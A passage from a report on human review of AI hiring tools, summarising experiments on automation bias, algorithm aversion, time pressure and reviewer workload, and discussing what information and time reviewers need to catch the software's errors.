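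It is less clear that any participant made a mistake. The four serious candidates were equally good, so no single choice among them was wrong, and a participant who could not separate them had little reason not to follow the recommendation. Automation bias, as defined earlier, requires other evidence that the advice is wrong. The only such evidence was that both recommended candidates belonged to the same group, and each participant saw the severe version of this just once. The harm appears in the choices taken together. It still matters to an employer, because a large pool of applicants will usually contain many who are about equally good, and a tie-breaker that keeps favouring the same group is discrimination.

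Participants who said the AI's recommendations were poor were still influenced by them. Their probability of favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when the severely biased system recommended non-white candidates. An employer therefore learns little by asking reviewers whether they rely on the AI.

Wilson and colleagues also looked at a possible remedy, an implicit association test, which times how quickly people sort words and pictures to detect associations they may be unaware of, in this case between race and social status. Some participants took it before screening CVs and others afterwards. Those who took it first tended to favour Black and Hispanic candidates about 13% more for well-paid jobs, and Asian candidates about 13% less for badly paid jobs. The University of Washington's own account of the study overstates this as a 13% drop in bias.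 The order of the tasks interacted significantly with the status of the job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The researchers also found no significant interaction between the order of the tasks and the AI's recommendation, so the test may have changed which candidates people favoured without making them less inclined to follow the AI. These results don't establish that adding the test to an employer's training would help.

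### Professionals who mostly ignored the grades

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, got a very different result from 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. The researchers, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, first asked 528 members of the public to play the applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and also played a game in which they could return or keep money lent to them. The HR professionals then "hired" applicants and earned more if the person they had hired had done more sums. The bankers "lent" to applicants and earned whatever one of them had paid back.

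Two kinds of AI predicted how well each applicant would do. The generic AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The fair AI left out gender and nationality. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with the help of the fair AI, the generic AI or neither. Those with an AI saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

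Even when the overall grades of two applicants differed by two steps (such as a plus against a minus), the professionals chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. They earned no more than professionals who had no AI, though most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

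Yet the generic AI made the outcomes more discriminatory. Professionals without an AI favoured women somewhat over men. With the fair AI this difference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. Italian applicants were also disadvantaged under the generic AI. Even advice that people mostly disregard can have this effect if it always favours the same group. As a hypothetical example, reviewers on their own might choose the woman in 53 of 100 pairs of a man and a woman. If an AI that always recommends the man makes them six percentage points more likely to choose him, they choose the woman in only 47 pairs. The reviewers may appear independent because they rejected the AI's candidate 47 times, but the AI has still turned a slight advantage for women into a slight disadvantage.

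Before the experiment, the professionals had said which kinds of applicant they favoured, and these preferences also affected their choices, about as much with an AI as without one. So when the AI graded men higher, reviewers who preferred men followed it more often than reviewers who preferred women. These preferences also explain how people could override the fair AI. It did not reduce bias over nationality, for instance, where Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that a fair AI might help prejudiced reviewers by giving them a neutral baseline from which to adjust, but they found no sign of this.

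The short summary in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI programmed to be fair as one that was not. That is true, but without the 55% figure, a reader could easily think overseers followed both kinds very often.

By the researchers' measure, the generic AI for hiring was the more accurate of the two, at 91% against 85%, although they did not check either model on a separate set of applicants. Discriminatory advice can therefore be accurate, and a reviewer who overrides it out of fairness may lose money by doing so. It is also unclear how much aversion the 55% reflects. Income and age are a strange basis for guessing who is good at sums, and a professional who thought so might have ignored any grade based on them, regardless of who or what produced it.

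### When one candidate is better

Neither experiment gave reviewers a recommendation that they could see was wrong by reading the file. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) came closer to doing so in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* They gave 694 French professionals who take part in hiring a job description for an HR manager and two CVs. One CV fitted the description, and the other was weaker in experience, education, languages and management skills. Some of the recruiters received no advice. The others received a recommendation for one of the CVs, either from the head of a recruitment agency or from an algorithm attributed to a fictional start-up. Some were recommended the weaker CV.

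Without advice, 36% of recruiters ranked the weaker CV first. After wrong advice from the human expert, 40% did, but the advice did not significantly change how recruiters scored the two candidates. After wrong advice from the algorithm, 55% did. On average, the recruiters who received the algorithm's wrong advice gave the weaker candidate the higher score.

The hit rate for the algorithm's wrong recommendations was about 45%. The combined results imply that about 30% of recruiters wrongly overrode the algorithm, ranking the weaker CV first when it had recommended the better one. In this experiment, wrong advice from the algorithm did harm, while correct advice barely changed the scores compared with no advice.

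The recruiters rated the human expert as more trustworthy than the algorithm, including when both gave wrong advice, but the algorithm influenced them more. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux are careful about calling this automation bias. More than a third of recruiters chose the weaker candidate without any help, and some of those who followed the algorithm may have supposed that it had spotted something they had missed, which would be sensible if they were unsure of their own judgement. But they could have supposed the same of the human expert, whom the company had used several times before, whereas the start-up had no record with the company.

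In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) made the errors easier to find and tested what would encourage people to look for them. Their 93 participants, nearly all students, used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. The researchers planted three errors in each set of applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could discover the errors only by clicking through from the opening screen to the applicants' own pages.

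A control group received basic instructions. A second group also read that such systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third group read about Article 22 of the GDPR and learned that they were responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasons.

The warning about errors made people check more. In the first task, the warned group opened about 15 pages of detailed information on average, against 8 in the control group. In the second, they spent 32 seconds on the transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, against 15 in the control group. But they did not choose significantly better. They picked 4.4 of the five suitable applicants in each task, while the control group picked 4.1 in the first and 4.5 in the second. The warned group was more satisfied with its decisions. The reminder about responsibility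 had no significant effect on checking, accuracy or satisfaction.

This bears directly on the AI Act, which calls for providers to help reviewers remain aware of automation bias. In this experiment, participants who received a warning clicked more and were more confident, but they were not measurably more accurate. This result should be read cautiously because the task was easy. Participants in every group made fewer than one wrong pick in five on average, so the warning had few errors to correct. Those who spent longer on the applicants' pages tended to choose better, although this may only show that careful people both read more and choose well.

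Kupfer and colleagues also use the term automation bias more loosely than this report does. They count participants who check little as more biased, whether or not they accept an error. By the stricter definition, their students showed rather little automation bias.

### Automation bias or algorithm aversion?

Researchers often use different standards to measure automation bias and algorithm aversion. To measure automation bias, they compare the choices of people who received bad advice with those of people who received none, and count any movement towards the advice. For algorithm aversion, the standard is the choices people would have made if they had followed good advice every time, and any shortfall counts. Most people move part of the way towards the advice, so the same group can show both.

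Wrong advice from the algorithm raised the share of French recruiters who chose the weaker CV by about 20 percentage points, and many of the recruiters also rejected the algorithm's advice when it was right. The European professionals showed a milder form of the same pattern. The generic AI shifted their choices against women, yet they turned down much of the advice that would have earned them money. The American participants could not show this aversion to good advice, because the candidates were equal and the participants had nothing to gain by following the AI more closely.

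Employers need to know whether reviewers follow good advice more than bad, and the evidence is discouraging. Gaudeul and colleagues found no difference in how much people followed a fair AI and one whose bias had been described to them. In Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, recruiters overruled 45% of wrong recommendations and 30% of correct ones, which is a small gap for professionals comparing just two CVs.

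The label matters in practice. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would presumably have helped the American participants, but it might have made the European professionals ignore even more of the fair AI's advice and bring back the gender bias that the AI had removed.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that no one can say for certain which difference matters most.

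| Experiment | Reviewers | Candidates | Reward for accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | US adults, mostly not recruiters | Equally qualified | No, a flat fee | Severe bias moved about 40 choices in 100 |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | Unequal, but hard to tell apart | Yes | Better-graded applicant chosen about 55% of the time |
| Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux | Professionals involved in hiring | One better on paper | None reported | Wrong algorithmic advice moved about 20 choices in 100 |
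| Kupfer and colleagues | Mostly students | Some lacked an essential requirement | No, course credits for some | More than four of five picks correct |

Professional experience is the most obvious possible reason that Wilson and colleagues found so much deference and Gaudeul and colleagues so little. Some of the American participants were not trying very hard, since they chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original trials, which the researchers had to discard.

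Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, offer some support for this view from outside hiring. They reviewed studies of people who analyse data with the help of AI, in fields such as medicine and education, and tried to explain why some found automation bias and others did not. Many of the studies that found it used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Others used experts but gave them a task unlike their normal work. Where experts did a task from their own job, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker, and the four studies that found none were all of this kind. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly.

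Hiring may benefit less from this than one would hope. Ziadeh and Knoche also point out that people lean on AI more when predicting the future from incomplete data than when checking a fact about the present. A doctor looking for a tumour on a scan can often see whether the software has marked the right spot, but a recruiter has to predict how someone will do in a job from a CV that leaves out much of what matters.

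The French experiment is also evidence against experience as a full explanation. Its participants were doing a task from their own work, and the more experienced ones were, if anything, more likely to choose the weaker CV after wrong advice from the algorithm, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. However, 63% of participants had never used such a system, and only 5% used one regularly. Hiring experience may be of limited help to reviewers who do not know how hiring software goes wrong. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that recruiters working with a low-quality AI learned to use it better, and that the more experienced recruiters accounted for this.

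A more recent experiment confirms that AI can influence professionals' choices. *From bias to balance* (Recouvreur, 2026) describes a study by Miles Yang of Macquarie Business School in which 238 HR professionals chose between candidates with and without disabilities. In complex decisions they chose the disabled candidate 34% of the time, against a neutral benchmark of 50%. A generative AI that reminded them to focus on relevant skills and fairness raised that figure significantly compared with a standard AI, and in some scenarios raised it above 50%. The researchers did not plant wrong recommendations, so the study did not measure how many errors HR professionals catch.

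**The difference between the candidates** explains more, at least in three of the four experiments. People relied on the AI most when the CVs were equally good, less when one was somewhat better, and least when an applicant clearly lacked something the job required. This is roughly what one would expect, since people need advice most when they cannot decide for themselves. It also means reviewers are likely to catch the errors that matter least in a discrimination case. A recruiter will probably notice that the software recommended someone without an accounting qualification for an accountant's job, but not that it ranked one of two qualified accountants higher because of his name.

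The European professionals are the exception. They had only weak evidence about who would be good at sums, but still made little use of the AI. This may be partly because they saw an overall grade and separate grades for six characteristics, which gave them seven things to disagree with instead of the single one in a bare recommendation.

**Pay for accuracy** should make people weigh advice more carefully, but of the four studies, only Gaudeul and colleagues offered it. The professionals would have earned more by following the AI but did not, so money alone did not overcome their reluctance. However, they had no way of learning that the AI was better than they were, and participants later complained about the lack of feedback. None of the experiments compared participants who were paid for accuracy with participants who were not, so they cannot show whether the incentive made any difference.

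In the European experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that agreed with their own views. In the American results, however, neither participants' association test scores nor their stated beliefs about race predicted whether they would follow the AI. They followed it both when it fitted common stereotypes and when it went against them. But among participants who said that the recommendations were unimportant to them, choices changed by an average of only 4% when a severe bias matched the usual stereotype, with white men recommended for the good jobs and other men for the bad ones. Their choices changed by 49% when the severe bias ran the other way.

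Wilson and colleagues think that the stereotypical bias was more obvious. That would fit an earlier experiment, *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), in which 260 people assessed candidates with an AI that favoured either German or Turkish applicants. According to Wilson and colleagues' summary, people relied on the recommendations less once they noticed the bias. If this explanation is right, reviewers may be more likely to miss kinds of discrimination they have not heard about. Bias against people with gaps in their CVs, or graduates of a particular college, would be harder to notice than the biases tested in these experiments.

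### What happens outside the laboratory

These percentages cannot be used to predict results at a particular employer. The American study's senior author, Aylin Caliskan, told the University of Washington that researchers can rarely get real hiring data because it is so sensitive. They therefore have to simulate the job in simplified form, which leaves out some things that would make a real reviewer perform better and some that would make them perform worse.

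A recruiter at work often knows the team with the vacancy, can phone an applicant about an odd entry in the CV, and may learn over several months where the software tends to go wrong. Recruiters may also be able to choose whether to use it. Kaya and Bogers describe how recruiters at Jobindex decide for each job whether to look at the recommendations, often based on how hard the job seems to fill. A laboratory study that requires participants to look at every recommendation cannot measure how well people judge when to consult one.

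On the other hand, experiments contain far more errors than a tolerable product would. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, the system misrated three applicants in every ten. People tend to trust a system more the longer it runs without a visible failure, so a reviewer who has approved 200 sound recommendations in a row is probably less alert to the next one than a student who has just read a warning. Participants also expect someone to evaluate them, so the control group may already have felt responsible. Kupfer and colleagues suggest this as one reason their reminder about responsibility had no effect. The participants had no other work to do, whereas automation bias is most common when people have several tasks and a heavy workload, as most HR departments do.

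Laboratory participants also do not have to defend an override to a manager, and no applicant loses a job because of a participant's choice. Real consequences might make a recruiter read more carefully, or might make it seem safer to agree with the software, and it is hard to tell which effect would be stronger.

Experiments also mainly test one of the two mistakes that automation bias can cause. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not point it out. Choosing the weaker of two CVs because an algorithm recommended it is an error of commission. Errors of omission may be much more common in a hiring department. If the software ranks a good applicant 400th and the recruiter stops reading at number 50, the recruiter misses that applicant without consciously accepting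 a wrong recommendation. An experiment that shows every participant two, five or ten applicants cannot measure how often this happens.

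## How much time does a reviewer need?

Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job and a proper review of each application takes six minutes. Reviewing them all would take 200 hours. Three recruiters who can each spare 20 hours have 60 hours between them, or 1.8 minutes per application. To give each application six minutes, the employer would need ten such recruiters. With only three, they could review 600 applications properly and leave 1,400 unread.

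At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 600-word CV takes two and a half minutes to read. A recruiter with 1.8 minutes cannot finish it, let alone work out why the software gave it a low score. The table gives rough estimates of what a reviewer can do in different amounts of time.

| Time per file | What a reviewer can do | What the reviewer cannot check | Hours for 2,000 files |
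|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | See the score and the latest job title | Almost everything else | 3 |
| 20 seconds | Find one or two facts, such as a required qualification | Whether the rest of the file supports the score | 11 |
| 1.8 minutes | Skim the CV for the essential requirements | The applicant's written answers and the reasons for the score | 60 |
| 6 minutes | Read the CV, compare it with the job, look into a surprising score and note a reason | Anything that needs a phone call or a second opinion | 200 |

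### How long recruiters take

Recruiters seem to review CVs faster than they think. For *Keeping an eye on recruiter behavior* (2012), the American job site TheLadders tracked the eye movements of 30 professional recruiters. They took about six seconds to decide whether a candidate might fit, although recruiters' own accounts had suggested four to five minutes per CV. When the company repeated the study in 2018, the average was 7.4 seconds, according to StandOut CV.

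TheLadders sells CV rewriting and recommends it in the same brochure, so it had an interest in showing that recruiters skim. Six seconds is also only the time for a first sort. Recruiters may well spend several minutes on the candidates who pass it, so both figures could be roughly right. But a candidate who fails the first sort gets only six seconds of review.

In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, recruiters working without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. They had an hour for 44 applications, or about 80 seconds each, though instructions and a questionnaire took up part of the hour. The files were short and the recruiters judged only mathematical ability, so 20 seconds may have seemed enough. Still, an employer that halves a reviewer's caseload cannot assume the reviewer will spend twice as long on each case.

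### Why low scorers get the least time

Employers rarely divide review time evenly among candidates. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) draws on evidence gathered from more than 30 UK employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them believed that their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose who went through. The ICO found that managers concentrated on high scorers and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low scorers, so the software was in effect rejecting people. Employers with many applications could not consistently show how they prevented this.

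The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them or study outcomes, so nobody knows how many of the rejections were mistaken. But its findings are a useful check on what organisations say about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures cover all uses of AI, and an organisation that checks some outputs may still leave most rejections unchecked. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

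In the ICO's example, a manager sees red, amber and green scores. Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 applicants are scored green, 600 amber and 1,000 red, and that the reviewers have the same 60 hours.

| Score | Candidates | Time for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 400 | 6 minutes | 40 hours |
| Amber, reviewed | 300 | 3 minutes | 15 hours |
| Amber, not reviewed | 300 | None | None |
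| Red | 1,000 | 18 seconds | 5 hours |

The managers in this example spend two-thirds of their time on the green files and a twelfth on the red ones, because they want to fill the post and the green files look most likely to help them do it. This puts most of their time where the software's mistakes matter least. If it wrongly rates someone green, an interviewer will probably find out, but no one will ever meet a candidate it wrongly rates red.

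The ICO's reasoning about the red candidates also seems to apply to the 300 amber candidates whose files nobody opened. If the employer rejects them, those decisions are solely automated too, even though a person decided the other 300 amber cases.

### What time pressure does to judgement

A hurried reviewer reads less and so misses facts that would show the software is wrong. Hurry may also make the reviewer rely more on the software because of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. A reviewer who sees the software's score first will start from it and adjust as they read, and may stop adjusting too soon if time is short.

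*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested this with members of the public. Participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants under time pressure saw a 60-second countdown for each alien, although they could still answer after it reached zero. The researchers measured how often people gave the same answer as the AI when a better one was available.

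In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without time pressure. Those who saw the AI's advice from the start followed its inferior recommendations 51% of the time without time pressure and 56% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second experiment, 316 people worked either with or without time pressure for the full 20 minutes. Time pressure significantly increased reliance on inferior advice among those who saw the advice from the start. Under time pressure, people who had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's relied on it less but took longer.

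The first experiment may have shown a weaker effect because people who had worked under a time limit kept hurrying when they no longer had one. If recruiters behave the same way, they may still review difficult files at the old speed after their employer relaxes the quota for those files.

Evidence from pathology suggests that time pressure can also affect the size of mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The staff worked first on their own and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

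The researchers counted a case of automation bias when someone first placed an image on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for DNA testing, and then switched to the wrong side after the AI placed it there. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each. But the average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seems to have made the resulting errors larger.

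With only 19 cases in each group and errors that varied widely, the difference in size could be chance, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it statistically. They did find that, across the images as a whole, participants moved significantly further towards the AI's estimate when time was short. The AI nevertheless helped on average. Under time pressure, the mean error was 15.3 points without the AI and 12.2 with it. (The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it does not mean that the pathologists caught 93% of the AI's errors.)

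The finding about larger errors concerns estimates, which can be slightly or badly wrong. It therefore applies more readily to a manager who adjusts a performance score than to a recruiter who makes a yes-or-no decision to approve a rejection. The time pressure was also artificial, since it came from a countdown, whereas pathologists and recruiters usually hurry because they have too many cases.

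Rosbach and colleagues describe studies in which time pressure made people rely more on automation and others in which it made them rely less. In one experiment on predicting students' performance, tighter time limits made it harder for people to move away from the AI's suggestion. Swaroop and colleagues also cite research in which time pressure increased implicit racial bias, which could affect a recruiter's decisions with or without AI. On balance, hurried reviewers probably defer more to advice they see first, but how much more is unclear, and none of these experiments involved hiring.

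### Why reviewers miss rare errors

As software improves, reviewers go longer without seeing a mistake. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* describes a hypothetical financial company that receives 20,000 applications and screens them with software that is 99.9% accurate. The software would still wrongly eliminate about 20 suitable people. A reviewer who spent 1.8 minutes on each file would work for an average of 30 hours between these errors.

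After 30 hours without finding an error, a reviewer begins to feel that careful reading is a waste of time. Psychologists have found a related effect in visual searches such as baggage screening, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Reviewing CVs is a different task, but a recruiter who expects to find nothing wrong is probably also more likely to stop looking early.

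The remaining errors may also be hard to recognise. The ICO says machine-learning systems can make mistakes about people whose circumstances differ substantially from those in the training data. A hurried recruiter may mistake an applicant with an unusual career for a weak candidate for much the same reason as the software.

Reviewers of very accurate software also have almost no room for mistakes of their own. Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of the 20 errors (90%) but wrongly overrules 18 of the 19,980 correct recommendations. The total number of mistakes stays the same, even though the false-override rate is below one in 1,000. The employer might still be content if the new mistakes only led to 18 unnecessary interviews.

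### Better software and less effort

Dell'Acqua uses a simple model to explain why people might try less hard as AI improves. A reviewer gains 1 from a correct decision and nothing from a wrong one. Careful checking always reveals the right answer, but the effort reduces the reviewer's gain by *C*. A reviewer who checks therefore gets 1 − *C*, while one who just follows the AI can expect 1 − *e*, where *e* is the chance that the AI is wrong. Checking is worth the effort only if *e* is greater than *C*.

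Let *C* be 0.1. If the AI is wrong about 15 candidates in every 100, the reviewer checks every candidate and corrects all 15 errors. If a better AI is wrong about only five, the reviewer stops checking and all five errors remain, so the better AI leads to worse decisions. In the full model, the AI is more confident about some candidates than others, so the reviewer checks the doubtful cases and misses the errors in cases where the AI seemed confident. As the AI becomes nearly perfect, decisions improve again because there are hardly any errors left to miss.

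Dell'Acqua acknowledges that real checking is far from perfect, so he also ran an experiment. He hired 181 freelance recruiters for an hour each, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They had to decide which of 44 applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview for a software job. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI, while others had one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always. He told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback on each decision, before the 32 that counted.

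The figures below are approximate, since they come from his statistical models.

| AI | Time per application | Followed the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | – | 72% |
| 75% accurate | 30 seconds | 53% | 75% |
| 85% accurate | 19 seconds | 74% | 74% |
| Almost perfect | 19 seconds | 85% | 85% |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with no AI. Recruiters with the stronger AI took about as long as those with no AI. Dell'Acqua describes the stronger AI's users as "falling asleep at the wheel", but it would be at least as accurate to say that the weaker AI made recruiters more attentive. The extra time they spent on each application fell from about 12 seconds in the first half of the task to about eight in the second.

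The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On simple yes-or-no decisions, the recruiters with the weaker AI were more accurate by about one percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did better on a ten-point scale that also reflected their confidence, but that difference was only borderline statistically significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The two groups received nearly identical instructions, in which one AI was described as having performed "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the other "well" with "some mistakes". He is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. He also points out that the recruiters with the stronger AI were right about 74% of the time but could have reached 85% by always following it.

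In this experiment, recruiters' final decisions were no better with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, though an employer might expect such an upgrade to prevent ten mistakes per 100 applicants. Dell'Acqua suggests that employers may sometimes get better results from a lower-quality AI, or from one designed to keep people engaged. This evidence is too slight to justify deliberately buying worse software, especially since applicants would suffer from any extra errors that reviewers missed. It makes more sense for an employer to check, after each upgrade, whether reviewers still read the files and catch mistakes.

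### Where to spend the hours

**Giving each reviewer fewer files** is the most direct remedy, but in the opening example it would require seven more recruiters. A cheaper way to reduce the caseload is to ask applicants at the start about fixed requirements, such as the right to work in the country. The ICO does not count the result as a decision, because the system only applies a static rule. If such questions removed 800 of the 2,000 applicants, the three recruiters would have three minutes for each remaining applicant. But extra time helps only if reviewers use it, and recruiters in the experiment on mathematical ability left much of their hour unused.

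Random samples are good for finding common faults. Reviewing 200 of the 2,000 files for six minutes each would take 20 hours. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, the sample would contain about ten errors, enough to alert the employer. If only one in 1,000 were wrong, the sample would have a roughly 82% chance of containing none. The 1,800 people outside the sample would still receive solely automated decisions.

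Managers could spend **more time on rejections and borderline cases** within the same 60 hours by giving one minute to each green candidate, three minutes to each amber and 84 seconds to each red. Green candidates need less time because an interviewer will assess them anyway. Borderline candidates are a natural priority because small errors in the score matter most near the cut-off. But some of the time saved should go to rejections, because the software may wrongly give a very low score to an applicant with an unusual career, and 84 seconds is still not much time to notice this. The ICO wants employers to apply human involvement consistently to all candidates at a given stage, but that need not mean equal time for each, provided that someone considers every file.

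**Openly automating decisions and offering a right of appeal** may be more honest than giving each case 18 seconds of human review, where the law allows it. The ICO recommends this approach for its imaginary financial company. The company tells applicants that software removes those who do not meet the minimum criteria, so any of the 20 people the software wrongly eliminates can reply that they meet the criteria. The company must correct the error quickly enough for the applicant to stay in the process. If 50 of the 1,000 red candidates appealed, reviewers would need 25 hours to give each appeal a serious half-hour review.

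Appeals work best when applicants can tell that the software has made a mistake. People know whether they have an accounting qualification, but they can hardly dispute a low score for "adaptability" without knowing how the software arrived at it or how other applicants scored. It is better to review such scores before rejecting anyone, even if the employer has to interview fewer applicants rated green to make time. For fixed criteria such as qualifications, automation with a quick appeal seems preferable to a review that is mostly a formality. In both cases, the employer could still check random samples for faults that nobody has complained about.

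### Is there a minimum number of minutes?

The laws described earlier set no minimum review time, and none of these studies supports one. Swaroop and colleagues set a 60-second limit and Rosbach and colleagues a 10-second limit to create time pressure, but neither team tested a series of limits to find when people begin to miss more errors. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters who took 30 seconds were not clearly more accurate than those who took 19, but they also had a different AI, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra time.

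It is easier to tell when a review was too short than to say how long one should take. If the CV and the applicant's answers take four minutes to read, a reviewer who rejects the applicant after 18 seconds cannot have read them in full. The decision may still be right, because the reviewer may have noticed that the applicant lacked a required qualification. But this is unlikely to explain quick rejections of nearly every low-scoring file.

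An employer could work out how long a review should take by having careful reviewers work at different speeds on a set of its own files that includes seeded cases, and noting the speed at which they start to miss more of those cases. It would need to repeat the test for different jobs, since a warehouse application may take much less time than one for a senior engineer. If applications for a particular job needed four minutes each, 60 hours would cover 900 of them. With 2,000 applicants, the employer would have to find more reviewers or openly automate some of the other 1,100 decisions.

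## What information does a reviewer need?

Even a reviewer with plenty of time will miss a bad recommendation if the file lacks the fact that would expose it. Suppose a woman applies for a job as a payroll manager. The employer's software gives each applicant up to 100 points, deducts one for every month without work in the past five years, and recommends rejecting anyone below 70. She was out of work for 14 months while being treated for cancer and has since recovered.

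| Criterion | Maximum | Her points |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant experience | 40 | 31 |
| Qualifications | 30 | 21 |
| Continuous employment | 30 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 68 |

Without the deduction, she would have scored 82 points and got an interview. If a past illness doesn't affect how well she would run a payroll, the recommendation is wrong, but a reviewer who sees only "68, not recommended" can't tell that.

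### What each item in the file can expose

A reviewer who has the original application can catch facts that the software misread or overlooked. Suppose the software had missed a six-month contract that the applicant listed under "other experience". It would then have counted 20 months without work instead of 14 and given her 62 points. To notice this, the reviewer needs both the CV and a list of the inputs the software used, because the error shows only when the two are compared. For a current employee, the reviewer needs the work record instead of the CV.

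The list of inputs also reveals what the software ignored. If the covering letter is not on it, nobody has considered the letter yet.

A reviewer who can see the criteria and weights can spot bad criteria as well as bad arithmetic. In this case, continuous employment counts for as much as qualifications, which is hard to justify for a job that depends on knowing tax rules. The reviewer can object to that weighting only if the vendor or the employer discloses it.

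Error rates and known limits help a reviewer decide how far to trust a score. If changing a CV's layout can raise or lower its score by five points, a two-point difference is a poor reason to reject anyone. Error rates for particular groups are even more useful. A tool might wrongly reject 5% of suitable applicants overall but 25% of those with career breaks. A reviewer who knew this would read the payroll applicant's file more carefully, although they could not tell from the figure alone whether the tool was wrong about her.

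A reviewer who knows the cut-off can see how narrowly someone missed it. The cut-off often has little to do with who could do the job. At micro1, a recruitment platform, the number of candidates that recruiters shortlist depends on how many interview slots are available (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*), so an applicant just below the line may still be suitable.

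A reviewer needs to see the candidates ranked below the cutoff as well as those above it, because some errors don't show up in any single file. For example, if 12 of the 40 people just below the cutoff have career breaks but only two of the 40 just above it do, the continuity rule is probably having a larger effect than anyone intended.

Finally, the reviewer needs evidence the software never had, such as the covering letter, a reference or a phone call. In this example, the reviewer could learn why the applicant stopped working only from that evidence.

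### Why independent evidence matters most

A second applicant might have the same experience, qualifications and 14-month gap, but have lost three jobs in a row for not turning up. The software would have identical inputs for both applicants, so it would give both 68 points. A reviewer with only the score, inputs and weights could check the sum for errors, but could not tell the applicants apart, however long the review lasted. To find a false or missing input, the reviewer needs evidence from another source. The corroboration rule in California's SB 947 is based on the same idea.

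Employers cannot simply ask everyone about their health, and some countries restrict such questions before a job offer. An employer could instead invite any applicant with a gap in their work history to explain it if they wish, or stop deducting points for gaps.

False inputs are common in hiring because applicants write their own CVs. Aka and colleagues tested what happens when recruiters also get evidence from an AI that interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and rates each of their skills. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, whose AI was used. Of 4,323 applicants for four technical jobs, 1,108 completed the interview. The researchers randomly divided these candidates between recruiters who saw only the CV and a keyword-based CV score, and recruiters who also saw a report on the AI interview. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing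 which recruiter had chosen them.

Among candidates chosen with the help of the report, 46% passed an interview, compared with 29% of the others. Recruiters who had the report tended to pick people with weaker CV scores but stronger interview ratings. The difference in pass rates is barely statistically significant, and passing an interview does not necessarily mean that someone will do the job well.

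In a second experiment, about 21% of candidates who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill, such as JavaScript, in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who scored 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's classifications. A recruiter who read only the CVs could have missed this problem, even with plenty of time.

The benefit was probably larger than most employers should expect, because both experiments dealt with junior technical jobs. Using the platform's past data, Aka and colleagues compared pairs of candidates, one who had passed the final interview and one who had failed. For junior roles, a model with only conventional information ranked the successful candidate higher 62% of the time, and adding the AI report raised this to 79%. For other roles, the figure rose from 78% to 86%. (Applicants paid for the extra evidence with their time, and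 about three-quarters of those invited never completed the interview.)

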